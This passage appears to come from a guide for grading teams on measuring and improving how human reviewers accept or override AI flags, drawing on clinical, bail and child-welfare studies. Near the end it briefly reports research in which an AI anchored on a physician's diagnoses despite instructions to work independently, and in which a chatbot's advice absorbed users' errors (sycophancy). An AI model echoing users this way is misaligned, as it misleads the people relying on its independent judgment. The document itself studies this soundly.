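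Muting repeated alerts, an obvious remedy, can remove the ones that matter. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting the sepsis software for eight hours after each alert, its ability to distinguish patients who would develop sepsis from those who wouldn't fell from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They suggest that early false alarms caused later warnings to be muted for patients who were about to develop sepsis.

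More precise flags may lead to the opposite problem, over-reliance. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a study of junior doctors in Australia, suggests that busy clinicians may automatically accept AI alerts that are usually right. This is a prediction, since the participants had apparently used only rule-based alerts.

### Whether prescribers were right to override alerts

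Hospitals have studied overrides for decades. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of prescribing alerts. Clinicians overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 percent of alerts, and assessors judged between 29.4 and 100 percent of the overrides appropriate. The ranges were also wide for individual types of alert:

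| Subject of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Risks for older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

The kidney alerts show how misleading an override rate can be. In three of the studies, clinicians overrode 74 to 78 percent of these alerts, and only 12 to 29 percent of the overrides were appropriate. (The review's summary range leaves out the 12 percent.) In a fourth study, clinicians overrode 97 percent, and 87.5 percent of the overrides were appropriate. The study with the highest override rate therefore also had the highest share of appropriate overrides, perhaps because so few of its alerts were useful.

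The share of overrides that are appropriate is also a poor measure of skill, because it depends on flag precision. A reviewer who dismisses every flag unread will be right 84.5 percent of the time if 15.5 percent of flags are real, but only 50 percent of the time if half are real.

Sampling also affects the figure. In the Saudi hospitals, two pharmacists assessed 307 overrides and judged 79 percent appropriate. They chose roughly equal numbers from most alert types, so warnings about duplicate drugs made up only 12 percent of the sample, compared with 80 percent of all alerts. Weighting each type by its number of overrides raises the figure to about 87 percent. The overall figure also hides differences between alert types. Most worryingly, only 62 percent of overrides of drug-allergy alerts were appropriate, and only 43 percent for new drug allergies.

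The emergency department study assessed the alerts that physicians heeded as well as those they overrode. Only 28 of the 382 alerts were clinically relevant. Physicians heeded 13 of those and overrode 15. Of the 354 irrelevant alerts, they correctly overrode 340 and responded wrongly to eight. The assessors couldn't decide about the other six.

Park and colleagues judged 92.4 percent of all the responses appropriate, but ignoring every alert would have been right 92.7 percent of the time. The more important result is that the physicians heeded just 46 percent of the relevant alerts, with a 95 percent interval of about 30 to 64 percent.

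The sample came from 20 medication alerts that physicians frequently overrode, which the researchers chose because they expected them to be less relevant, so 28 in 382 probably understates the whole system's precision. The assessors' initial agreement was only moderate on whether an alert was relevant (kappa 0.47) and only fair on whether the response was appropriate (0.28), so a different panel might have classified some of the 28 differently.

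### Responses to AI-generated flags

Most of these prescribing alerts came from fixed rules, which often take little account of the individual patient. AI systems can be more selective. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, an Israeli hospital's machine-learning system produced almost 100 times fewer medication alerts than its earlier rule-based system, and the alerts were five times more clinically relevant.

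In the prescription study by Liu and colleagues, the AI flagged 77 prescriptions, of which 62 had real errors. Two junior pharmacists accepted 61 of the 62 correct flags and 5 of the 15 false ones. Without the AI, they had found only 34 of the 62 errors. Because the AI missed none of the errors, the study can't show how the pharmacists would have handled a prescription with an error and no flag.

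*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 patient visits at clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. A language model checked the clinicians' notes and gave a green, yellow or red response. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but could then proceed without changing anything. Penda tracked how many visits were "left in red," meaning the model's last response in at least one category was red. For a comparison group, the software ran without showing its responses.

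At first, clinicians left 35 to 40 percent of visits in red whether or not they saw the alerts. After Penda fixed technical problems and began coaching clinicians, the rate fell to 20 percent in the group that saw alerts and stayed at 40 percent in the comparison group. Independent physicians who didn't know which group a visit came from found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, funded the study and helped analyze it.

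However, a lower left-in-red rate is not always better. The physicians found a treatment error in 68 percent of visits where the final treatment response was red, and a diagnostic error in 46 percent of visits where the final diagnosis response was red, so clinicians may have been right to leave many of these alerts unresolved. Penda also showed clinicians how their rates compared with their colleagues', which could have encouraged some to follow wrong alerts.

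AI flags can still frustrate reviewers. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 18.5 percent of 65 radiologists agreed that false alerts were rare enough to be acceptable, and 3.1 percent said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. Like other surveys of trust, this one doesn't show which alerts the radiologists dismissed.

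### How to judge dismissals

Organizations often learn more about accepted flags than dismissed ones. In the German screening study, follow-up tests found 204 cancers among the 1,077 alerts that radiologists accepted. The radiologists dismissed another 1,156 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues do not yet know how many of those pointed to missed cancers, and plan to check using two to three years of follow-up data. A grading team can check its decisions much sooner by regrading a sample of both accepted and dismissed flags.

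Suppose a larger exam has 10,000 answers and the same rates as before, so there are 1,160 flags, 180 of them real. Reviewers act on 220 flags and dismiss 940. The team randomly selects half of the flags acted on (110) and a quarter of those dismissed (235), then mixes in some unflagged answers so that graders can't assume every answer had a flag. At least two graders assess each answer blind, as they would for any reference answer, and write down any problems they find. If the flag identified something they may have missed, another grader decides.

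Suppose the graders find that 70 of the 110 flags that reviewers acted on were real, along with 10 of the 235 that they dismissed. Because the team sampled the groups at different rates, it has to multiply these counts by two and four, which gives 140 and 40 real flags. It can then report four rates:

| Rate | Invented exam | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Acted-on flags that were real | 140/220 (64%) | 61/66 (92%) |
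| Dismissed flags that were false | 900/940 (96%) | 10/11 (91%) |
| Real flags acted on | 140/180 (78%) | 61/62 (98%) |
| False flags dismissed | 900/980 (92%) | 10/15 (67%) |

Of the exam reviewers' dismissals, 96 percent were correct, compared with 91 percent of the pharmacists'. The exam reviewers' figure is higher mainly because most of their flags were false. They dismissed 22 percent of the real flags, while the pharmacists dismissed only one of 62. The third and fourth rates are better for judging reviewers because they do not depend directly on how many flags are real.

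The third rate, the share of real flags acted on, is uncertain because the sample contains few dismissed real flags. Finding ten in a sample of 235 is consistent with between about 22 and 72 among all 940 dismissals, which would put the rate between 66 and 86 percent. If the team forgot to weight the samples, it would calculate 70/80, or 88 percent, and overestimate how often its reviewers act on real flags.

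### Auditing unflagged items

A log of responses to flags does not include problems that both the AI and the reviewer missed. Estimating how common these errors are requires auditing a random sample of unflagged items.

The unflagged problems that reviewers miss can outnumber the correct flags that they dismiss. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had radiologists check mammograms that an AI or another radiologist had already marked. The second readers dismissed only 13 of 316 correct cancer findings. But in 52 readings where the first reader had missed a cancer, they found it in 20 and missed it in 32. These figures combine AI and human first readers, and some of the cancers may have been hard for anyone to see.

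The Nairobi study shows that a reassuring signal can be wrong too. When the model's last response was green, physicians still found a diagnostic error in 20.5 percent of visits and a treatment error in 33.6 percent. For decisions about which tests to order, error rates were about 30 percent whether the response was red, yellow or green, so the color did not help clinicians identify those errors. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, so the exact rates are uncertain.

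The false omission rate is the share of unflagged items that have a problem. In the invented exam, the AI leaves 8,840 answers unflagged, and 20 of them have problems, a rate of 0.23 percent. If reviewers find eight of those problems on their own, 12 remain as omission errors. An audit should report both the false omission rate, which describes the AI, and the number of omission errors, which describes the final grades. It should also separate unflagged answers that a reviewer read from those that no one saw.

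A high false omission rate doesn't show that people would have done better. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* applies this point to mammograms that an AI would rule out without human review. Of 85,220 such scans, 223 were from women with cancer, a false omission rate of 0.26 percent. But radiologists had also missed 82 of those cancers in ordinary practice. Counting only the 141 they had caught lowers the rate to 0.17 percent.

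Audits of rare problems need large samples. If the team regrades 500 of the 8,840 unflagged answers, it has a 32 percent chance of finding no problems at all. By the rule of three, a clean result would still be compatible with up to about 53 problems among the unflagged answers. The team can use its time better by sampling more heavily from the kinds of answers that the AI handles poorly, such as hand-drawn diagrams, provided it chooses answers at random within each group and weights the results.

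Reviewing unflagged items can also correct errors directly. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in the US food-assistance program. When staff checked only flagged cases, 21 jurisdictions met the target if the AI flagged all detectable errors, and 17 did if it flagged 60 percent of them. When staff also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, the numbers were 27 and 25.

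To find out whether the absence of a flag makes reviewers less careful, a team needs a comparison like the one in the prescribing experiment. It can hide all flags on a random share of the queue and compare how often reviewers find problems there with how often they find them when flags are visible. Both rates should include only problems that the AI missed, since those may also be harder for people to find.

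## Finding the cause before changing anything

A manager who sees almost no overrides may tell reviewers to be more skeptical. If overrides are rare because the AI is accurate, that advice will make the grades worse. For each of four common patterns, the table gives explanations that reflect well or badly on the reviewers and a check that helps tell them apart.

| Pattern | Innocent explanations | Worrying explanations | Check |
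|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides near zero | The AI is very accurate, or the cases are easy | Reviewers lack time or skill, or expect blame if they override | Regrade a random sample of accepted recommendations blind. If many are wrong, have reviewers judge similar items with the AI's output hidden |
| Overrides very high | An update made the AI worse, reviewers know something it doesn't, or the answer key is wrong | Reviewers distrust right recommendations or misjudge the work themselves | Regrade a random sample of overridden items blind, and sort overrides by question and stated reason |
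| Overrides falling over time | The AI improved, cases got easier, or reviewers learned when it is right | Reviewers check less, have less time, or face more pressure to agree | Each term, plant comparable items with known answers and the same mix of right and wrong recommendations |
| One reviewer far from the rest | Harder cases, special expertise or few items | The reviewer misreads the rubric or is less skilled | Adjust for case mix and small numbers, then give the reviewer and several colleagues the same random items |

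### Skill, time and blame

If regrading shows that reviewers accept many wrong recommendations, the team can give them similar items with the AI's output hidden and no deadline. Reviewers who still get these wrong can't do the task well enough, and a warning about automation bias won't help them. If reviewers get the items right, the team can restore the deadline for a random half to see how much time pressure matters. Any drop in accuracy that time pressure doesn't explain comes from the recommendation itself, either because reviewers believe it or because they feel safer following it.

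Bail decisions provide some evidence that protection from blame affects how people use recommendations. In Kentucky, judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Albright found that recommendations for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed decisions even when the algorithm's risk predictions stayed the same, so the judges were not responding only to new information about risk. This is consistent with judges feeling less exposed to blame for a mistake when a recommendation supports their decision.

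Public pressure can also lower override rates temporarily. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by released defendants hardly changed. Learning or deference could explain why radiologists came to disagree less with their AI, but neither fits the judges' temporary shift well. A team that sees override rates fall should therefore also ask what happened to reviewers who overrode the AI and turned out to be wrong.

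### Missing information and faulty answer keys

Reviewers often justify overrides by saying that the AI lacks context. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes transcripts of team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports of possible child maltreatment. The teams decided which reports to investigate. For a random subset, they made an initial decision and then looked up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would be placed outside the home within two years.

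The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but called those in the middle "useless." When a score conflicted with their view, they usually looked for a flaw in the score.

Some of the workers' reasons were sound. The tool did not use the new report, so it could not account for a fresh injury. Workers also declined to open some investigations because the family already had a social worker or a counselor. But workers sometimes explained scores by the parents' criminal records, which the tool did not use. The transcripts don't show whether the workers' decisions were right. A grading team can check whether the AI lacked the information that a reviewer cites, and whether overrides that cite it are usually correct.

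An override may also serve a goal that the AI's prediction leaves out. *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), calls this the omitted payoff problem. For example, a judge may accept a risk score but impose a heavier sentence than it suggests because the crime deserves it. Reviewers need to agree on the goal before anyone scores their overrides as mistakes.

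In grading, the answer key may be wrong. Suppose the key to a chemistry question gives the wrong unit. The AI follows the key and fails answers with the correct unit, but the markers pass them. Anyone who scores the markers against that key will conclude that the markers are rejecting correct recommendations. If several otherwise accurate markers override the AI in the same direction on the same question, a subject expert should solve the question without looking at the key.

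### When outcomes are known only for some decisions

Some outcomes become known only if the decision goes a certain way. A released defendant may be arrested again, but nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. This is called the selective labels problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that assuming detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded history doesn't solve it, because the judge may have detained them for reasons that are not in the data.

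Exam appeals create the same problem. Suppose two markers each give 40 wrong grades. One wrongly fails 30 students and wrongly passes 10, while the other does the reverse. If half of the wrongly failed students appeal and nobody appeals a pass, the records will show 15 errors for the first marker and 5 for the second. Regrading a random sample of all exams avoids this problem, and is possible because the answers still exist.

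Courts cannot regrade cases, so Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes from the near-random assignment of 37,855 cases to 62 bail judges. Because the judges saw similar mixes of cases, a judge who released everyone would have shown how often the whole group committed misconduct. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100 percent.

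This gave a misconduct rate of 14.7 percent for all defendants, with a standard error of 1 percentage point. A more flexible method gave 13.5 percent. The rate among defendants whom judges released was 15.9 percent, so the judges did not seem to be choosing safer people than they would have at random. The researchers repeated the estimate for defendants below various risk scores to see how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate. On average, the judges' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's.

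### When reviewers get different cases

A reviewer's numbers may be unusual because their work is unusual. A marker who overrides 22 percent of recommendations when the team's rate is 10 percent may be ordinary if three-quarters of their answers have hand-drawn diagrams, on which the team overrides 25 percent. As with the control limits for monthly override rates, it is fairer to compare the reviewer's total overrides with the total expected for the items they handled.

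This case-mix adjustment accounts only for differences that the log records. If colleagues pass their most confusing scripts to a senior marker, that marker will still look too ready to override. Random assignment solves this because it makes every reviewer's cases similar on average, including in ways that nobody recorded. A team can assign just some of its answers at random, such as a tenth, and compare reviewers on those.

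When assignment is random only within groups, comparisons have to stay within those groups. In the bail court, one set of judges worked most daytime shifts, and others covered nights, weekends and holidays. Angelova and colleagues therefore adjusted for the shift and time, because night judges may see different arrests from daytime judges.

### When small numbers make ordinary reviewers look extreme

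Even when reviewers judge identical cases, chance will make some of them look unusually good or bad. Suppose a team has 50 equally skilled reviewers whose overrides are right 60 percent of the time, and an auditor checks 20 overrides from each. About three reviewers will be right on 40 percent or fewer, and two or three others will be right on at least 80 percent. A manager who retrained the bottom three would probably see them improve at the next audit even if the training did nothing.

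Shrinkage corrects for this by moving each reviewer's result toward the group average. It moves results based on few items the most:

adjusted rate = group average + *B* × (reviewer's rate − group average)

*B* = τ² / (τ² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p* is the group average, *n* is the number of items the auditor checked for that reviewer, and τ is the standard deviation of reviewers' true rates. To estimate τ², the analyst takes the variance of the observed rates and subtracts the variance due to chance, which is about *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* if every reviewer has the same number of checked items.

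Suppose the average in another team is again 60 percent, but reviewers' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. A reviewer is right on 6 of 20 overrides, or 30 percent. *B* is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.012) = 0.45, so the adjusted rate is 46 percent. If the reviewer had been right on 60 of 200, *B* would be 0.89 and the adjusted rate would be 33 percent. Both raw rates are 30 percent, but the second is much stronger evidence of a problem.

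Shrinkage can also make a poor reviewer who has handled few items look closer to average, so it is better for deciding whom to examine next than for clearing anyone. The average should come from comparable people, such as other trainees when the reviewer is a trainee.

Angelova and colleagues tested whether differences between judges lasted. They calculated shrunken estimates from the first half of each judge's cases and compared them with results from the second half. A judge whose estimate was one point worse than another's in the first half did 0.69 points worse in the second, on average. So some judges really were better than others, but the researchers considered most individual estimates too imprecise to tell whether a particular judge was good or bad.

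### What the better bail judges did differently

The judges overrode 12 percent of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain. The 10 percent of judges who outperformed the algorithm differed from the rest mainly in how they used information the algorithm did not have.

Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate the judges' release decisions using only the recorded information. The better judges achieved lower misconduct rates than the model that imitated them, which suggests that the other things they considered improved their decisions. The weaker judges did worse than their model, so whatever else they considered seems to have made their decisions less accurate. A grading team with enough data could run the same comparison for its reviewers.

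The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They also became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on release. In a survey about setting money bail, they placed more importance than the better judges on demographic factors such as race, and less on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Years of experience did not distinguish the two groups, so seniority is a poor substitute for checking someone's overrides.

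### Child welfare workers who saw wrong scores

In August 2016, the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score from 1 to 20 to help workers decide which calls to investigate. For some families, the software wrongly read items in their history as zero, so workers saw a score that was too low or, less often, too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault as a natural test of how workers treat wrong scores, comparing the scores they saw with the ones they should have seen.

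Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and around 30 percent of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose true score was higher, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families. The workers had therefore identified many of the families whose risk the displayed score understated.

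They could do this without noticing that the score was wrong. They still had the caller's account and the county's records, which held the correct history, and many had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. A marker who sees only the AI's summary of an essay would not have this protection.

Workers were less successful when the displayed score was too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated these cases about as often as cases with correct scores. At the top, some cases were flagged, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close them without an investigation. Workers investigated 66 percent of all flagged cases and 57 percent of those flagged by mistake.

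The fault did not affect cases at random, so part of the pattern could come from differences between the families. In a 2022 paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova adjusted for the true score, the worker, the month and the type of allegation. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high for cases with understated scores as for similar cases with correct scores. Once investigated, the cases with understated scores were also more likely to lead to services or a reopened case, so these families were probably at greater risk than even the true score indicated. There was slight evidence of automation bias in the wrongly flagged cases, but there were only 41 of them.

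The follow-up evidence also has a selective labels problem, because it covers only families that workers chose to investigate. It can show that many of the investigations were justified, but not how many endangered children the workers missed.

### The child protection experiment

Grimon and Mills (2026) avoided that problem in *Better Together?* by using hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. Their randomized trial ran for 17 months in a large Colorado county and included 4,681 children. Teams of about five workers met each weekday to decide which reports to investigate, and they investigated about 30 percent.

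The researchers randomly assigned each household to have a risk score available or not, and the household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. In the group with scores, the team heard the full allegation and could then see a score from 1 to 20 for each child, with the highest in the household displayed most prominently. The score predicted a child's chance of removal to foster care within two years, which ranged from less than 0.5 percent for a score of 1 to about 48 percent for a score of 20. It was based almost entirely on past records that the workers could already look up, and it ignored the new allegation. Workers chose whether to consult the score and did so in at least 73 percent of cases.

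#### Workers alone and workers with the score

The main outcome was an index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment, such as injuries and exposure to drugs. It was 0.05 standard deviations lower when workers had the score (*p* = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21 percent (*p* = 0.068). The share of children with extremely high harm, about 1.5 percent in the group without scores, fell by 60 percent, but the researchers had not registered that comparison in advance. They had registered the six types of visit in the index but not the method of combining them, and a simple count of visits gave a weaker result (*p* = 0.10). The evidence for a benefit is therefore promising but not overwhelming.

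Workers achieved this without following the score more closely. The total number of investigations stayed the same, and workers with the tool were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children than workers without it. They did choose different families within each range of scores. The children they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm, and investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited, up from 6 percent. A manager who tracked only agreement with the algorithm would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

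The teams' notes suggest a reason, since workers discussed custody, siblings and recent changes in the family more often when they had the score. Grimon and Mills think the score saved them the effort of piecing together a family's history, which left more attention for the current allegation. The gains were concentrated in complicated cases, including those in which teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. Timing may also have helped, because these teams saw the score before they deliberated, while the Douglas County teams saw it after they had decided.

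#### The algorithm alone

No group of families had the algorithm decide alone, because the law requires some investigations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They started with the children for whom workers had no score:

- If the workers and the algorithm would have made the same decision, they used the child's actual outcome.
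- If only the workers chose to investigate, they assumed that the child would have done no worse without an investigation, which favors the algorithm.
- If only the algorithm would have investigated, they reduced the child's actual harm by an assumed benefit and tried a range of values for it.

Workers with the score still did better than this favorable estimate of the algorithm alone, unless the benefit of an investigation was implausibly large. However, the difference was within the margin of error. The experiment therefore directly supports giving workers the score, but the claim that they outperform the algorithm depends on a calculation. The algorithm also had no information about the new allegation, and one that did might perform better.

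Relying on the algorithm alone would also have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers investigated without it. The extra investigations did not appear to reduce harm to those groups more than workers with the score did.

Grimon and Mills also asked whether the county should require an investigation for the highest scores. Without the tool, children with a score of 20 whom workers chose not to investigate later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a mandatory rule might have protected some of them. With the tool, the figure was 0.1. Workers still declined to investigate many of the highest-scoring children, but they had become better at choosing which ones, so requiring investigations would probably have added little protection.

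## Changing training and the review procedure

A remedy can change how often reviewers follow the AI, or it can improve their choice of when to follow it. Warnings, bonuses and extra clicks mostly change how often reviewers follow it, so they help those who rely on the AI too much or too little and may harm those whose reliance was about right.

| Diagnosis | Typical measurements | Remedies to try first | Main cost |
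|---|---|---|---|
| Too much reliance | Reviewer follows the AI on more disagreements than the benchmark; low RSR | Judging first; equal effort to accept and to correct | Time per item; more right recommendations rejected |
| Too little reliance | Reviewer follows the AI on fewer disagreements than the benchmark; low RAIR | Figures on who was right in past disagreements; a second person to break ties | Regrading; a second person's time |
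| Poor discrimination | RAIR and RSR add up to about 100 percent; *d′* near zero | Practice on the AI's real errors; accuracy figures by case type; different reviewers | Reference answers; training hours |

Reviewers who make mistakes even when the AI's output is hidden need training in the subject first, and AI can help with that training. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a cancer-diagnosis experiment, participants who had AI help only during training later got 71.0 percent of cases right on their own, compared with 67.8 percent for those who never had AI help.

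### Practice on the AI's real errors

In this kind of training, reviewers judge old answers shown with the AI's original recommendations, some right and some wrong, and see the reference answer after each one. Everyday marking rarely gives this feedback, so a reviewer can override the AI for years without learning which overrides were mistakes.

The organizer has to decide which errors are worth teaching. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for any group of similar items:

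coverage = AI errors in the group / all AI errors

error ratio = AI errors in the group / right recommendations in the group

Suppose 80 answers in the 1,000-answer example contain hand-drawn diagrams and the AI is wrong on 30 of them. This group contains 30 of the AI's 100 errors, so its coverage is 30 percent. Its error ratio, wrong answers divided by right ones, is 30/50, or 0.6. Stringham and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.5, at which the AI is wrong one time in three. There may be less to teach about better models. On a set of school math problems, five groups passed the cutoff for GPT-3.5-turbo and accounted for 38 percent of its errors. For GPT-4o, one group passed and accounted for 11 percent of its errors.

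Twenty people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, then said whether they would use an AI for each of 20 exam questions. After a lesson on the AI's strengths and weaknesses, 18 of the 20 people were better at predicting where it would fail. The study had no untrained comparison group and used the same questions both times, so seeing the questions again may explain part of the gain. Accuracy also fell on some subjects, from 64 to 12 percent on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied the lesson's descriptions to questions they didn't fit. Training should therefore include examples that seem to fit a description but don't, such as diagram answers that the AI marked correctly.

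A person who correctly predicts that the AI will be wrong may still not know the right answer. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) had earlier taught people the same descriptions. According to Stringham and colleagues, final accuracy improved on an image task but not on the exam questions. A marker who learns that the AI is poor at diagrams still has to be good at marking diagrams to correct its mistakes.

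*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) found that people were more accurate when they read descriptions of where an AI fails. They overrode more of its systematic failures, though not consistently, and relied on it more everywhere else. The researchers suggest that knowing which group of cases contained the errors made the AI seem more dependable on the rest. Such descriptions are therefore one of the few remedies that could reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, but someone has to find the failure patterns again after each major update of the AI.

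### Accuracy figures and confidence signals

The simplest figure to give reviewers is the AI's overall accuracy, but it may not affect their trust for long. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* cites an experiment in which a stated accuracy figure strongly affected people's trust at first, but the effect faded quickly once they saw the model at work.

Figures by case type are more useful, especially if they cover only past disagreements. In the 1,000-answer example, a marker who hears only that the AI is 90 percent accurate might defer to it in every disagreement. A breakdown by confidence would show that the AI is usually right in high-confidence disagreements and usually wrong in low-confidence ones.

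Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested a combination of general and case-specific accuracy figures in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, their follow-up to the 2025 trial of AI-trained physicians. They randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to two groups. Both groups diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a colored traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning, and the treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent interval 1.4 to 13.9).

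This is encouraging for an intervention that requires so little effort from the physicians, but the interval is wide, and the trial can't show which of the two signals worked because they were given together. The combined score for all six cases also doesn't show whether physicians rejected more of the bad advice, made better use of the good advice, or both.

A bigger uncertainty is how the traffic light would handle natural errors. The researchers planted the mistakes in ChatGPT's recommendations, so other models had a good chance of spotting them. Models may well make the same natural errors as each other, and the light would then be green on a wrong answer. People find such agreement persuasive. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, AI teammates misled people on 1.7 percent of the questions the people had first answered correctly, but on more than 10 percent when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer. A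 grading team that wants to use such a signal should first check how often it turns red on the AI's natural errors. The team also has to pay for three more model runs per answer.

Confidence signals have worked less well in other experiments. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved visual puzzles with an AI's predictions. They recovered from 37.5 percent of its wrong predictions when they saw its probabilities and from 16.2 percent when they saw written explanations, but the differences between conditions were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.055). Raees and Papangelis also list showing the AI's uncertainty among the interventions that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

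Showing the AI's two most likely answers may help reviewers who reject too much good advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI's first choice was right. When it was wrong, accuracy changed by 5.3 points, which could be chance. The method is useless for pass/fail grading, where the top two answers are always pass and fail, but it could work on a ten-point scale.

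### Why general AI literacy is not enough

Many organizations start with a general lesson on how AI works and why it makes mistakes. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a short version on 36 Estonian high school seniors. One group spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it wisely. The other read only a brief introduction. Each student then solved eight math puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

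| | Accepted wrong recommendations | Rejected right recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Brief introduction | 55.9% | 19.1% |
| Literacy text | 48.7% | 36.8% |

Only the increase in rejections of correct recommendations was statistically significant. In signal detection terms, the group averages give a *d′* of about 0.7 without the literacy text and 0.4 with it, and the criterion falls from about 0.5 to 0.15. The students seem to have become more suspicious without getting better at finding errors.

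The study had too few students to rule out a useful reduction in over-reliance. The procedure may also have inflated the number of rejections. Students had to say whether they would use the recommendation before choosing their own answer, and the experimenters removed ChatGPT's answer from the options of anyone who declined. A student who declined a correct recommendation only because they wanted to check it could not choose it afterwards. Puppart and Aru also cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce over-reliance. One of those texts warned specifically that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data.

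Longer lessons with practice look more promising. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French middle-school students, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop where they practiced predicting whether a prompt would work, checking the answer and asking again. Two days later, all the students solved science problems with a chatbot. After a poor prompt, the workshop students asked a follow-up question 59 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the others. The workshop students were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

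The school assigned whole classes by timetable instead of randomizing students, and 27 workshop students missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. No one tested whether the habits lasted. Still, the contrast with the four-minute text suggests that practice matters more than information. A department with only two hours for training would probably do better to spend them on its own AI's mistakes.

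### Judging before seeing the AI

Asking reviewers to record a judgment before they see the AI's answer is meant to stop them from adopting that answer without thinking. But reviewers must then do the whole task themselves every time, so the AI saves much less labor.

The evidence that reviewers make better decisions when they write down their own analysis before seeing the AI's is mixed. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a customized version of GPT-4. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis first, while others wrote down their own before seeing it. The AI-first group scored 85 percent on average and the physician-first group 82 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Physicians without AI scored 75 percent. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most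 to patients, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the physician-first group.

That doesn't make AI-first the safer choice. The AI alone scored 87 percent and the researchers planted no errors, so deferring to it usually gave the right answer. The trial provides little evidence about what happens when the AI is wrong.

Everett and colleagues also found that the AI can anchor on the human. In the cases they examined, the AI's output included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 3 percent of the time when it worked first, and 48 percent of the time when it received the physician's answers along with the case, even though it was told to analyze the case independently. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) found that users' errors also carried over into a chatbot's advice and made it worse. Lessons in AI literacy and prompting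 reduced the problem but didn't remove it. A grading system should therefore generate its recommendation before the marker enters anything, or at least without access to the marker's score.

Making an initial judgment doesn't stop the AI from influencing reviewers either. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates before seeing an AI's. On average, they then moved about halfway toward the AI's estimate (a weight of advice of 0.51), and its influence was stronger under time pressure. Whether halfway was too far depends on how accurate the AI and the experts were. A team that asks for initial judgments without allowing time for them may lose much of the benefit.

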